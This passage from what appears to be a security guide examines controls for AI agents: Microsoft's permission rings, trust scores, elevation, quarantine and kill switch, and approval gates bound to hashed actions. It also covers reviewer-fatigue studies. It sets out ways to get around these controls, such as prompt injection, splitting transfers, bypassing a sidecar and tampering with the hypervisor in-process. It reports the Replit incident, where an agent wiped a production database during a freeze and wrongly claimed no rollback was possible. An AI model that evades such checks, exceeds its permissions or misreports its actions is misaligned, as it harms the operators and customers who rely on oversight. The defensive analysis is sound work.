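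The objection is also weak against limits that require no prediction. The shop can bar the refund agent from ever exporting the customer list, even if it can't predict the agent's next step. Such limits can prevent most of the danger from an agent with a narrow job. A general assistant is harder to limit, because an action that is dangerous in one task may be the purpose of another. Under the three-property rule, for example, a user who wants to move private code into a public repository needs an exception from the owner, because the task requires the same combination of permissions as the attack.

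## Permission rings and how they decide what an agent may do

Limits as exact as the refund agent's $40 cap require new work for every task. Permission rings are a coarser control. An operator sets up a few ranked privilege levels, and software assigns one to each agent and one to each action. An agent can take an action only if its level is at least as privileged as the level the action requires.

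Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source packages that control agents while they run, uses rings in this way. Its creator, Imran Siddique, explains in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* that the idea came from operating systems. The rules are in Microsoft's May 2026 draft specification, *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control*. The Agent Hypervisor is the part of the toolkit that supervises agents during a session.

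### How the toolkit places agents and actions

The toolkit has four rings, numbered 0 to 3 from most to least privileged. An agent's ring depends on its effective score, a measure of trust between 0 and 1:

- above 0.95, with consensus: Ring 1;
- above 0.60: Ring 2;
- anything else, including an agent with no score: Ring 3.

No score is high enough for Ring 0. An agent that scores 0.97 but has no consensus goes into Ring 2. The specification treats consensus as a yes-or-no input and does not define who has to agree. Most of its rules are mandatory, but it only recommends that the hypervisor demote an agent whose score falls below the threshold for its ring.

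To place an action, a developer first describes it in a fixed format. The description names the function that performs the action and the function that undoes it, if there is one. It also records whether the action is fully, partly or not at all reversible, whether it only reads data, and whether it is administrative. The hypervisor then applies four tests and stops at the first that fits:

1. An administrative action needs Ring 0.
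2. An action that changes something and cannot be undone needs Ring 1.
3. An action that only reads needs Ring 3.
4. Any other action needs Ring 2.

The hypervisor refuses every Ring 0 action that an agent requests. These actions need a human site reliability engineer, someone who keeps production systems running, to vouch for them through a separate channel. The hypervisor allows any other action if the agent's ring number is equal to or lower than the action's.

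The comparison is simple and hard to get wrong, but it relies on the developer's labels, and reversibility is often a matter of judgment. Microsoft's *Execution Sandboxing*, a tutorial for the toolkit, classifies one kind of software deployment as irreversible but gives another kind an undo function. The tutorial also shows how to manually override a custom action's ring.

The second test catches only actions marked as not reversible at all, so a partly reversible action needs Ring 2, the same as a fully reversible one. The hypervisor also doesn't check how long the undo function will work, so an edit that the shop can reverse for ten seconds needs the same ring as one it can reverse for a day. The toolkit automatically reverses earlier steps when a later step fails, but a fraudulent edit that succeeds doesn't count as a failure, so somebody has to notice that it needs to be undone.

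### What each ring allows

A separate check limits the resources an agent can use. These are the default values in the specification:

| Ring | Network | Files | Tools running at once | Calls per second | Burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | All | 32 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | Yes | All | 16 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | Listed destinations | Its own folders and any it has been granted | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | No | None | 2 | 5 | 10 |

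Agents in Ring 3 also cannot start other programs, while agents in the other rings can.

The last two columns describe a token bucket, a common way to limit the rate of requests. Each agent has a bucket of tokens, every call uses one, and the bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full. An agent in Ring 3 can make ten calls at once, but the hypervisor refuses the eleventh. A second later, the agent can make five more.

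Two permissive defaults contradict the specification's own principle that a check should fail closed. An empty list of network destinations for Ring 2 allows every destination, so an operator who forgets to fill it in gives the agent access to the whole internet. And if the hypervisor cannot find a rate limit for an agent's ring, it applies the Ring 2 limit, which is four times as high as the limit for Ring 3.

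### Where the trust score comes from

The ring rules use the effective score without specifying how to calculate it. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a companion specification, describes a score from 0 to 1,000. Each agent starts with 500 points and has a cryptographic identity tied to a human sponsor's email address. The score combines five measures: policy compliance (25%), security behaviour (25%), output quality (20%), efficient use of resources (15%) and cooperation with other agents (15%).

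Other software sends signals about these measures, from 0 for bad to 1 for good. By default, each signal moves a measure one tenth of the way towards the signal's value. If an agent has 800 points on every measure and receives the worst possible signal for policy compliance, that measure falls to 720. If the total is the weighted sum, it falls by 0.25 × 80 = 20 points, to 780.

Averaging keeps one mistake from ruining an agent's score, but it also means that repeated mistakes lower the score slowly. If the same agent received fifty such signals in a row and its other four measures stayed at 800, it would still have 601 points, or 0.601 after dividing by 1,000, which is enough for Ring 2. The specification also allows direct deductions of 100 points multiplied by the severity of an event. If an operator reported policy violations as events of this kind, the agent would be demoted much sooner.

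Three other rules change the score. Agents that have worked with a misbehaving agent also lose points, and the loss halves with each step away from it, up to two steps. An agent can cap the score of an agent it creates, which stops an attacker from gaining trust by creating new agents. Scores also decay by 2 points an hour after the last good signal, though never below 100. An agent that finished work at 8 p.m. with 970 points would have 950 at 6 a.m. and no longer qualify for Ring 1.

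Dividing by 1,000 in these examples is an assumption. Microsoft also defines a second trust score, from 0 to 1, for plugins and forbids developers from mixing the two scores. Neither specification gives a formula for converting either score to the effective score that decides an agent's ring.

The developer's program may supply the score itself. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the documentation for the installable package, has a quick-start example in which the developer types a raw score of 0.85 into the code, and the agent goes into Ring 2. Connecting an outside scoring service is optional, and without one, the ring assignment is only as reliable as the person who chose the score.

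A failed lookup can also raise an agent's score, because the software substitutes the starting value of 500 for a score it cannot retrieve. Microsoft lists this under failing closed, but 500 is also the default level at which the toolkit generally permits actions, so an agent with a true score of 200 would benefit from the failure.

### Temporary elevation

An agent can ask to move to a more privileged ring for a limited time. Its request states the current ring, the ring it wants, a duration and a reason. The hypervisor refuses the request in any of these cases:

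- the target is Ring 0, or is no more privileged than the current ring;
- the agent already has an active elevation in the same session;
- its trust score is missing, or is below 0.50 for Ring 2 or 0.85 for Ring 1;
- the target is Ring 1 and no sponsor has vouched for the agent.

An elevation lasts 300 seconds by default. The agent can ask for longer, but the hypervisor caps any request at 3,600 seconds (one hour). An operator can end the elevation early. When it ends, the agent returns to its normal ring. A timer function removes expired elevations, so the software that runs the hypervisor has to call it regularly.

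The sponsor's attestation is a piece of text attached to the request. The specification requires it to be present for Ring 1 but does not describe how the hypervisor should verify it. The sponsor does not have to be a person, and Microsoft describes trusted agents that vouch for less trusted ones. In one of its diagrams, an agent with a score of 0.92 sponsors an agent with a score of 0.45, and the sponsored agent gains access to Ring 2. If the sponsored agent misbehaves, both lose trust.

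When an agent creates a child agent, the child's ring cannot be more privileged than the parent's effective ring, which includes any elevation. Without this cap, an agent in Ring 3 could create a helper in Ring 1 and ask it to take actions that Ring 3 does not allow. The specification does not define what happens to a child created during an elevation once the parent returns to Ring 2. A careful implementation would check the child's ring again at that point.

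As of June 2026, none of this worked in the free public preview, which included the functions for requesting elevation but rejected every request. Microsoft reserved the working feature for an Enterprise Edition.

### A refund agent with a score of 0.80, then 0.87

Suppose the shop from the previous section runs its refund agent under these rules. The agent's score of 0.80 puts it in Ring 2. Mara asks it to correct the delivery note on order 1182. The edit changes data in a way the shop can undo, so it requires Ring 2 and the hypervisor allows it.

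Mara then asks for the $40 refund. The shop cannot take back a payment once it has gone out, so a refund needs Ring 1, and the hypervisor refuses it. The agent requests elevation, but the hypervisor refuses that too, because the agent's score of 0.80 is below the 0.85 that Ring 1 requires, whether or not a sponsor has vouched for the agent.

A month later, the agent's score has reached 0.87. It asks again, this time with a sponsor's attestation, and gets Ring 1 for 300 seconds. When an agent changes rings, the rate limiter gives it a new bucket with the limits of the new ring. Starting with a full bucket, the agent could make up to

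100 + 50 × 300 = 15,100 calls

before the elevation ends. If the agent had asked for the full hour, the limit would admit 180,100.

Other limits would often apply first. Ring 1 allows 16 tools to run at once, so if each refund took two seconds, the agent could complete 8 a second, or 2,400 in five minutes. At $40 each, those refunds would still total $96,000.

The sponsor had one refund in mind, but for five minutes the approval lets the agent take any irreversible action that its tools and credentials allow, even one unrelated to refunds. The agent also has unrestricted network and file access during that time. A limit on the refund tool's arguments would still restrict the tool to order 1182 and $40, but the shop has to add that limit separately. An approval can also cover a single tool call, which suits a payment better.

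Routine irreversible work is awkward under this scheme. A shop that issues fifty refunds a day could request fifty elevations, keep the agent permanently in Ring 1, or relabel refunds as partly reversible so they need only Ring 2. Relabelling takes the least work but removes the protection for every refund.

### A good record does not stop a new attack

A high trust score does not prevent prompt injection, because the score summarises what an agent has already done, while the injection depends on what it reads next. If the refund agent has behaved well for months and has a score of 0.97, a customer's ticket with hidden instructions can still manipulate it on the first attempt. The good record makes the attack worse, because it has put the agent in a ring where it can do more damage. The score falls only after other software detects the harmful action.

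An agent would also keep its score and its ring if a developer replaced its model with a weaker one. The toolkit's identity record contains a name, a cryptographic key, a human sponsor and a list of capabilities, but no field for the underlying model.

The toolkit tries to detect sudden changes by comparing how often the agent took each kind of action in the past hour with how often it did so over the past 30 days. It measures the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two patterns match and grows as they differ more. By default, a value above 0.5 raises an alert.

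The detector reacts strongly to an action that the agent has never taken before. If one of the agent's last 20 actions is of a new kind and the rest match its usual pattern, the divergence is about 0.95, and the toolkit raises an alert. But an agent that issues refunds all day can send one to an attacker without changing the frequencies. The toolkit also needs at least five recent actions before it can raise an alert, and the alert comes only after the action has happened.

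Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* confirms that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection. Reading an untrusted document also does not change the agent's ring. Elastic least privilege, the budget scheme from the previous section, handles this case better because it restricts a session as soon as untrusted text enters.

Scores are more useful for limiting agents that are untested or unreliable. A newly installed agent starts with little access, and one that keeps failing gradually loses access. Both are good reasons to use a score to remove privileges, but weaker reasons to use one to grant the right to make irreversible changes.

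Microsoft reports that 644 tests pass and that working out an agent's ring takes 0.3 microseconds. The tests are evidence that the code follows its rules, and the check is fast enough to run on every call. The published figures don't measure how many attacks the rules would stop.

### Sensitive reads and unrelated permissions

Any action that only reads data needs Ring 3, unless it is administrative. Reading the customer list therefore needs the same privilege as reading the weather, and every agent has that privilege, even one with a score of zero. The rule ranks actions by how hard they are to reverse, which works for edits and payments but not for secrets, because seeing a customer's bank details can't be undone.

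The resource limits for Ring 3 partly make up for this. Agents in that ring have no network or file access, so they have fewer ways to obtain private data or send it anywhere. But the specification always allows agents to run tools, and a tool can query a database for the agent. The tutorial even lists web search and file reading as suitable tools for Ring 3. Whether a Ring 3 agent can read a file therefore depends on where the tool runs and whether the developer runs the resource check as well as the ring check.

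Reading data becomes more dangerous when an agent can also send it. In Microsoft's example, an agent is allowed to read a database and post messages on Slack. It could copy the customer list into a public channel, and the toolkit would allow both steps because it judges each action alone. A developer might reasonably mark posting as reversible, since Slack users can delete their messages, and an agent in Ring 2 could then publish the list.

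The other weakness is that rings put all permissions in a single order, as they did in Multics. Suppose the shop also has an agent that installs new versions of its website. Issuing a refund and installing a new version are both irreversible under the toolkit's rules, so both agents need Ring 1. The rings then don't prevent the refund agent from replacing the website or the website agent from issuing refunds.

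Microsoft's *Use four execution rings instead of RBAC for runtime privilege* (2026) records the decision to use rings rather than role-based access control (RBAC), in which an administrator defines roles such as "refund clerk" and gives each one its own permissions. Microsoft chose rings because fixed roles do not reflect whether an action is reversible or whether trust in an agent has fallen, and because it did not want to invent a role for every agent. It accepts that rings are coarser than roles, so detailed permissions still have to come from other rules and approvals.

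The toolkit can add a list of allowed or forbidden tools for each agent. This solves the problem if the refund agent's list contains only its three tools. It helps much less if the list depends on the ring. In one of the tutorial's examples, an agent in Ring 1 can use every tool except one that deletes a database. Under that rule, the refund agent would gain almost every tool in the shop by earning a good score.

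### Conflicting thresholds

*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), an April post on a Microsoft blog, gives much lower score thresholds for each ring than the toolkit's specification, which followed in May.

| Rule | Ring 0 | Ring 1 | Ring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, normal placement | Never by score | Above 0.95, with consensus | Above 0.60 |
| Specification, temporary elevation | Never | 0.85 or more, with a sponsor | 0.50 or more |
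| Specification, "ring enforcer" | – | 0.70 | – |
| Blog post, on the 1,000-point scale | 900 or more | 700 or more | 400 or more |

The specification has three trust thresholds for Ring 1. It sets 0.95 for permanent access and 0.85 for five minutes of access, which makes sense because an agent can reasonably need less trust for temporary access. The third threshold, 0.70, is harder to explain. The specification lists it as the score at which the ring enforcer, the component that allows or refuses actions, grants access to Ring 1, but the enforcer's procedure compares only rings and does not use the score. One developer might therefore ignore the number, while another might let in every agent above 0.70, which would make the other two thresholds pointless.

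The blog post differs more seriously from the specification in its thresholds. An agent with 920 points out of 1,000 would reach Ring 0 under the post's thresholds and could change the policies that restrict it, while the specification would put an agent with a score of 0.92 in Ring 2. The post also states that new agents start in Ring 3, although the 500 points they receive would be enough for Ring 2. It describes all these thresholds as configurable, so they may only be examples, but a team that copied them would have a very different system from the one specified.

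Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* calculates the score differently, using four components instead of five, with policy compliance counting for 35%. Idle agents lose no points in their first week, whereas the identity specification deducts 2 points an hour. The guide also sensibly limits score increases to 50 points a day and bars agents from changing their own scores.

Small differences in the score threshold can change an agent's ring. Under the guide, a new agent with a verified sponsor starts with 600 points (0.60). The specification requires a score above 0.60 for Ring 2, so the agent starts in Ring 3. The tutorial requires 0.60 or more, so the agent starts in Ring 2 and can change data on its first day.

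The tutorial also sets lower rate limits of 1,000 calls a minute for Ring 1, 100 for Ring 2 and 10 for Ring 3. Under these limits, the refund agent could make about 5,000 calls during its five-minute elevation instead of 15,100. Both sets of limits belong to the same product. The tutorial's package is a thin wrapper around the hypervisor package, according to Microsoft's *Agent Runtime*.

### Quarantine and the kill switch

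Quarantine is one of two responses, beyond demotion, that the toolkit offers when an agent misbehaves. It is meant to isolate the agent temporarily, for five minutes by default, so that somebody can investigate. According to a note in the specification, Microsoft's own implementation stores quarantine records but does not enforce them, although the tutorial describes a quarantined agent as unable to take new actions. An operator could therefore mark the refund agent as quarantined while it continued to issue refunds.

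Developers can close this gap themselves. The toolkit has a function that reports whether an agent is in quarantine, and the program that runs the agent's tools can call it before every action.

The kill switch ends an agent's run. An operator can use it directly, and it also applies to agents that exceed their rate limits repeatedly, attempt actions outside their ring or behave unusually. The hypervisor first tries to pass the agent's unfinished steps to a substitute agent, if the developer has registered one. If that fails, it marks the steps for reversal. This keeps a half-finished order from being abandoned, but the substitute may carry out a step that an attacker planted.

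To stop the agent, the hypervisor calls a function supplied by the developer and waits up to five seconds by default. If there is no such function, or if it crashes or takes too long, the hypervisor records that it did not terminate the agent, which may still be running. The specification then requires the hypervisor to remove the agent from the kill switch's register, even after a failed attempt. Read literally, this means there would be no function to call on a second attempt unless somebody had registered the agent again.

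Operators should therefore have another way to stop an agent, such as shutting down its container or revoking its credentials. Revoking credentials works even if the agent keeps running, because the payment service will reject its requests.

### Processor rings and rings in software

The toolkit borrows its ring numbers from computer processors, where the core of the operating system typically runs in Ring 0 and ordinary programs run in Ring 3. The processor enforces the boundary, as it did in Multics. An ordinary program that tries to write to the operating system's protected memory triggers a fault, and the program cannot turn off this check because it cannot access the settings that control the check.

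Processor rings also assign privilege differently. A program runs in Ring 3 because the operating system started it there, and its record doesn't earn it a move to Ring 0, while agents in the toolkit can earn promotion from Ring 3 to Ring 1.

Microsoft describes the toolkit's boundary as middleware in the application layer and states that it does not isolate agents through the operating system or hardware. According to toolkit documentation quoted in a Runtime Guard article, the policy engine and the agents run in the same process, meaning a single running program with shared memory. The hypervisor's quick-start example also loads the hypervisor as a library inside the developer's own Python program.

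The risk of an agent tampering with the hypervisor depends on the agent's tools. The refund agent can only request three fixed functions, so it has no obvious way to do this. A coding agent might be able to run Python in the same process as the hypervisor. An injected instruction could then make it change the variable that stores its ring, or call a forbidden function directly, skipping the check. A shell running under the hypervisor's user account could also let it edit the policy files.

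Setup mistakes can have the same effect without an attacker. If a developer installs the toolkit's policy engine but forgets to load any policies, the engine allows every action, while the dashboard may still show the agent as governed. Microsoft recommends a strict mode, in which the engine blocks every action that no rule allows.

Developers can move the checks out of the agent's process. The hypervisor can run as a separate web service, and the April blog post describes running the toolkit as a sidecar, a second container beside the agent's own. Code in the agent's container then cannot easily change the policy engine's memory. But the sidecar can check only the requests that reach it. If the agent holds the payment service's credentials and can connect to that service directly, it can bypass the sidecar. Complete mediation requires the operator to block that route or keep the credentials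 out of the agent's reach.

Later releases include stronger isolation. Microsoft's *Agent Sandbox*, a separate package that had reached version 5.0.0 by September 2026, runs an agent's code in a container, a small virtual machine or a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Its Docker containers have no network access by default, cannot gain extra privileges and cannot change the main file system. Microsoft describes enforcement by the operating system kernel as structurally stronger than a guard inside the process, but advises a security review before anyone relies on that option in production.

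The sandbox package's documentation covers isolation but describes no fix for the unenforced quarantine or the conflicting thresholds, so operators should test both in whichever version they install. Isolation does not replace detailed permissions. A sandbox can keep the agent's code away from the ring checker, but it can't stop a refund to the wrong customer, because the refund goes through a connection that the sandbox has to allow.

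## Which actions wait for a person, and what one approval covers

An agent with the right ring, tools and credentials can still refund the wrong customer. A permission check can only allow or refuse a call, which doesn't suit an action that is usually right but harmful when wrong. With an approval gate, software outside the model holds the tool call until an authorised person approves or rejects it.

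Many production agents already have such a gate. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 systems rely on some form of approval while the agent runs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most systems with a gate request approval for each command or call separately. An agent can make hundreds of calls in a session, so operators need a rule for which ones to hold for approval.

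### Sorting actions by reversibility, impact and environment

AWS's guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agent actions into three tiers, each with its own rule. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and they simply run. Notify actions are medium-risk and run while an operator is kept informed. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and they wait for a person to approve them. It recommends that the gateway handling the agent's tool calls enforce the tiers, rather than leaving them only in a document.

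In the earlier shop example, the refund agent could read order 1182 without asking and correct its delivery note if it notified Mara, but it would need a person's approval before paying out $40. Notification works only while somebody can still undo the action. Mara can fix a wrong delivery note until the parcel leaves, but a message about a completed payment would reach her too late to stop it.

Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine how much impact it has. A deleted scratch file can't be recovered, but nobody needs it. A 90% discount on every product takes a minute to reverse, but hundreds of customers may have ordered by then. Under a literal reading of AWS's rule, a person has to review the scratch file's deletion because it is irreversible. An operator who applies the rule that way will fill the approval queue with trivial requests.

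*Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of the software development platform GitLab, sorts tools by whether they read, write or delete. An administrator gives each tool one of three modes. "Always Allow" runs the tool without asking, "Always Ask" shows the user a card to approve or reject its use, and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent. By default, tools that read run without asking, and tools that write or delete need approval. A project can set a stricter rule than its group, but not a looser one, so a project's maintainer can't remove an approval step that the group's owner requires.

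These categories are easy to apply but coarse. With the default settings, correcting a typo and permanently deleting a resource produce the same kind of card. GitLab's documentation is also inconsistent. Its default table sets writes and deletions to "Always Ask", but its rules for resolving settings give any unconfigured tool "Always Allow". Administrators should test what happens with a newly added tool. If the governance service keeps failing, the agent receives no tools, which is the safe outcome.

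Neither scheme accounts for where an action takes place. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* describes an incident at the company SaaStr in July 2025. A coding agent on the platform Replit ran a destructive command against the live database during a code freeze and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and one credential gave access to both the development and production databases. The same command would have done very little damage in a development copy. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked.

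*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, October 2026) presents a framework for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers across many machines. The framework makes the environment part of its approval rule. Staging, one such environment, is a copy of production used for testing.

| Kind of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Runs | Runs | Runs |
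| Propose (draft a change) | Runs | Runs | Runs, and a person reviews the draft |
| Act (change something) | Runs | Runs with a notification | Waits for approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Refused |

An agent needs a person's approval to delete a program in the development environment. In production, it can't request that approval because Kubernetes refuses the deletion. The agent can still draft the deletion as a proposed change, which a person reviews and merges like any other change to the system. This takes longer than clicking a button, but it leaves a record of the deletion and makes it possible to undo.

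Narasimha's sample policies do not match his table. One refuses every deletion of a workload by an agent, in any environment. Another lets an agent restart a program in production with approval but has no rule for restarts in development, where the default is to refuse. A team that copied it would give agents more freedom to restart programs in production than in development. Narasimha describes the samples as illustrative and offers no measurements of the framework.

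The order in which software applies the tiers matters, however an operator defines them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) puts refusals first, then automatic approvals, and sends whatever remains to a person. A broad rule that allows all edits in a folder then cannot override a refusal to edit one file inside it, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person instead of running.

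### One held call in the Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's *Tutorial 38* shows how the toolkit from the previous section holds a call. Suppose the shop has another agent that pays suppliers, and it tries to transfer $5,000 to account ACC-789. The amount and account come from the tutorial's example.

1. The policy engine finds a rule that matches. It requires approval for transfers and names two groups of approvers, treasury-ops and compliance.
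2. The toolkit pauses the call and passes a request to the approval handler, a function that the developer supplies.
3. The handler notifies somebody, for example through Slack.
4. A reply comes back with a yes or no, the approver's name and a reason. After a yes, the transfer runs. After a no, the agent's program receives an error.
5. If no reply arrives within the time limit, five minutes by default, the toolkit refuses the transfer.

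The toolkit also refuses if the developer never supplied a handler or if the handler crashes. If a rule forbids an action outright, the toolkit blocks it without asking anyone. The gate fails closed in these cases, and Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* list a decision to fail closed on policy evaluation errors too.

The rest of the example is much weaker. The policy allows any type of action that it doesn't mention, the opposite of Huang and Zhou's order. If the agent has a second payment function that reports its action type as "payout", it can send the $5,000 without approval. The transfer rule, by contrast, requires approval too often. It is called "approve-large-transfer", but its condition matches transfers of every size.

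The rule names two groups, treasury and compliance, but the transfer runs once the handler returns a single approval with a single name. A reader could easily take the list to mean that both groups must agree. In a different example for the toolkit, where the action is deleting a user's record, Microsoft sets a minimum of two approvals and a 30-minute limit, but the tutorial's rule has neither setting.

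The approver's name is a string that the handler fills in. The tutorial's first handler approves every transfer and returns "treasury-ops@company.com" as the approver, although nobody in treasury has seen the request. The audit log then stores that address. According to a comment in the code, developers should call an outside service in production. Even then, the handler has to take the name from an authenticated login and check that the person belongs to a permitted group, because the tutorial's policy doesn't.

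A more elaborate handler automatically approves transfers under $1,000 during business hours. It has two gaps. If a request contains no amount, the code treats the amount as zero and approves the request. An agent under an attacker's influence could also send the $5,000 as six smaller transfers, and no person would be asked to approve any of them.

A real approver would also struggle to decide from the tutorial's notification. It lists the names of the rule and the policy, the type of action, the two groups and the time, but not the amount or the account. It has an asterisk, meaning any agent, instead of an agent's name. Jane, the approver in Microsoft's sample reply, would know only that some agent wants to make a transfer. AWS recommends that a request describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the steps so far.

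A timeout that refuses a request after five minutes protects the shop's money, but a supplier may go unpaid because Jane was at lunch. AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, and monitoring the length of the queue. According to the UT Austin lecture, an operator's absence during an emergency should never count as permission.

### Tying an approval to one exact action

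Suppose Jane does see the details and approves the $5,000 transfer to ACC-789. The agent then reads an email that falsely claims the supplier has changed banks, and it issues the transfer to ACC-456 instead. If the gate recorded only that Jane had approved "a transfer", it lets this one through and the attacker gets the money.

European rules for remote payments had already addressed this problem by requiring the code that authorises a payment to be linked to the amount and the payee, as Kodathala and colleagues explain. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. Microsoft has since adopted the same idea for its toolkit in ADR 0030, a design decision that ties a fresh approval to a fingerprint of the exact operation. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) dates the decision's acceptance to 13 September 2026.

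The fingerprint is a hash, a short value that a program calculates from data of any length. Changing a single digit of the data changes the hash. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes in detail how to build approvals on hashes. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. One company, EMILIA Protocol, proposed it, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

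In Schrock's scheme, software first writes the proposed action, including the tool, the target and every argument, in a fixed format. Otherwise, two programs might list the same details in a different order and get different hashes. Jane's device displays the action, and she signs a record containing its hash with a cryptographic key that only she can use. Before paying, the payment service calculates the hash of the transfer it is about to make. A transfer to ACC-456 gives a different hash from the one Jane signed, so the service refuses it.

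The hash has to cover every argument, because an approval tied only to the amount and payee would still let the agent change the payment date or the currency.

The signed record also contains a hash of the policy, an expiry time and a random number that makes the approval usable once. Each of these stops a payment that the action's hash would let through:

- *Policy version.* At 10:05 the shop discovers that somebody has been altering suppliers' bank details, and it adopts a rule that staff must phone a supplier before paying. Jane's approval still matches the transfer to ACC-789, but she gave it under the old policy. The two policy hashes differ, so the service requires a new approval.
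- *Expiry.* The payment system breaks down for a week, and meanwhile a fraudster takes over ACC-789. The amount and account number are the same as before. In Schrock's example, a $2.4 million wire transfer, an approval lasts 15 minutes, so last week's approval has no effect.
- *Single use.* The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again. The second request is identical to the first and has the same hash. The service refuses it because it has already recorded the random number as used.

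In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about agents, a tool call that fails still uses up its approval. Jane gets more approval requests as a result, but this is the right choice for payments, because a timeout doesn't show whether the bank paid. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that software at the gate can limit how many attempts it admits, but can't guarantee exactly one payment after an uncertain failure unless the tool provides suitable guarantees. Somebody should therefore check the bank account before approving a second attempt.

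In Schrock's scheme, limiting an approval to one use also depends on services sharing one list of used approvals. Two payment systems with separate lists could each accept the same approval once.

A hash of the arguments can fail if the arguments only point to the recipient. Suppose the transfer tool takes a supplier number and looks up the bank account itself. If somebody changes the account in the supplier's record after Jane approves, the arguments and their hash stay the same, but the money goes to the new account. The UT Austin lecture's remedy is to store the facts the reviewer relied on and check them again just before the action runs. If one has changed, the program stops and prepares a new request. The shop would store the account number that was in the supplier's record when Jane looked at it.

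### What the approver sees, and who checks the answer

For Schrock, the gravest risk is that an approver signs one action while believing it is another. If the screen shows ACC-789 while the device signs the hash for ACC-456, every later check succeeds. His draft therefore requires the device to build its display from the same data it hashes, not from a separate description. For especially valuable actions, the approver must also see the amount and payee on a second display that the approval service's operator did not create, such as a message the payment service sends to the approver's device through a separate channel. Even with these measures, a valid signature does not prove that the approver understood the action.

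Many approval systems let the agent write the text that the person reads. Kodathala and colleagues object that the person then approves a description, which may differ from what the agent does. Schrock allows the agent to add a reason of up to 280 characters, but requires the device to show it as plain text, labelled as the agent's unverified claim. Otherwise, an agent that has read a malicious email could use the reason to repeat the attacker's story about a change of bank.

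The protection also depends on where the check takes place. It is strongest if the payment service refuses any transfer without a valid approval. A check in separate software between the agent and the service can stop a manipulated agent, but a person who controls that software's code can bypass it. In the weakest arrangement, the transfer runs with or without approval, and the approval is only a record for auditors. Schrock requires vendors to declare which arrangement they use.

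*ADR-132* (2026), a design record in the documentation of the TYPO3 content management system, describes two such mistakes that TYPO3's developers fixed in August. If the software failed to record an approval, it logged a warning and ran the action anyway, so an agent could carry out a destructive call with no record of who had allowed it. The software also compared the action with the version the person had reviewed, but only when the approval came through one of its two screens.

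### How often people say yes

Even when an approval is tied to exactly the right action, the person who gave it may have clicked without reading. Software companies call this approval fatigue. The most detailed figures on it concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts around the time the feature launched in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the figure as 97%. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful, because the commands and the users may also have changed.

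Neither figure is proof that anybody was careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer accepts 97%. Anthropic found that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People evidently do refuse some requests, though a developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

Researchers can measure attention directly only if they know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

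These numbers are alarming, but they are probably somewhat worse than in ordinary work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not harm their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change that has a model answer most prompts in place of the user. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

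People also set agents to skip the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover any Python or Node script, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Poor review sometimes leads to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the approval was automatic, often because the user had turned off approval prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file. These reports show how approval fails but not how often,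 because nobody files a report when a prompt prevents a loss.

### Two studies of people reviewing agents

People catch more bad requests when they have more information, but they take longer to review them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted, and the file name looks ordinary. Approving the call would release the data, even if the approval were tied by hash to that exact call.

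Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

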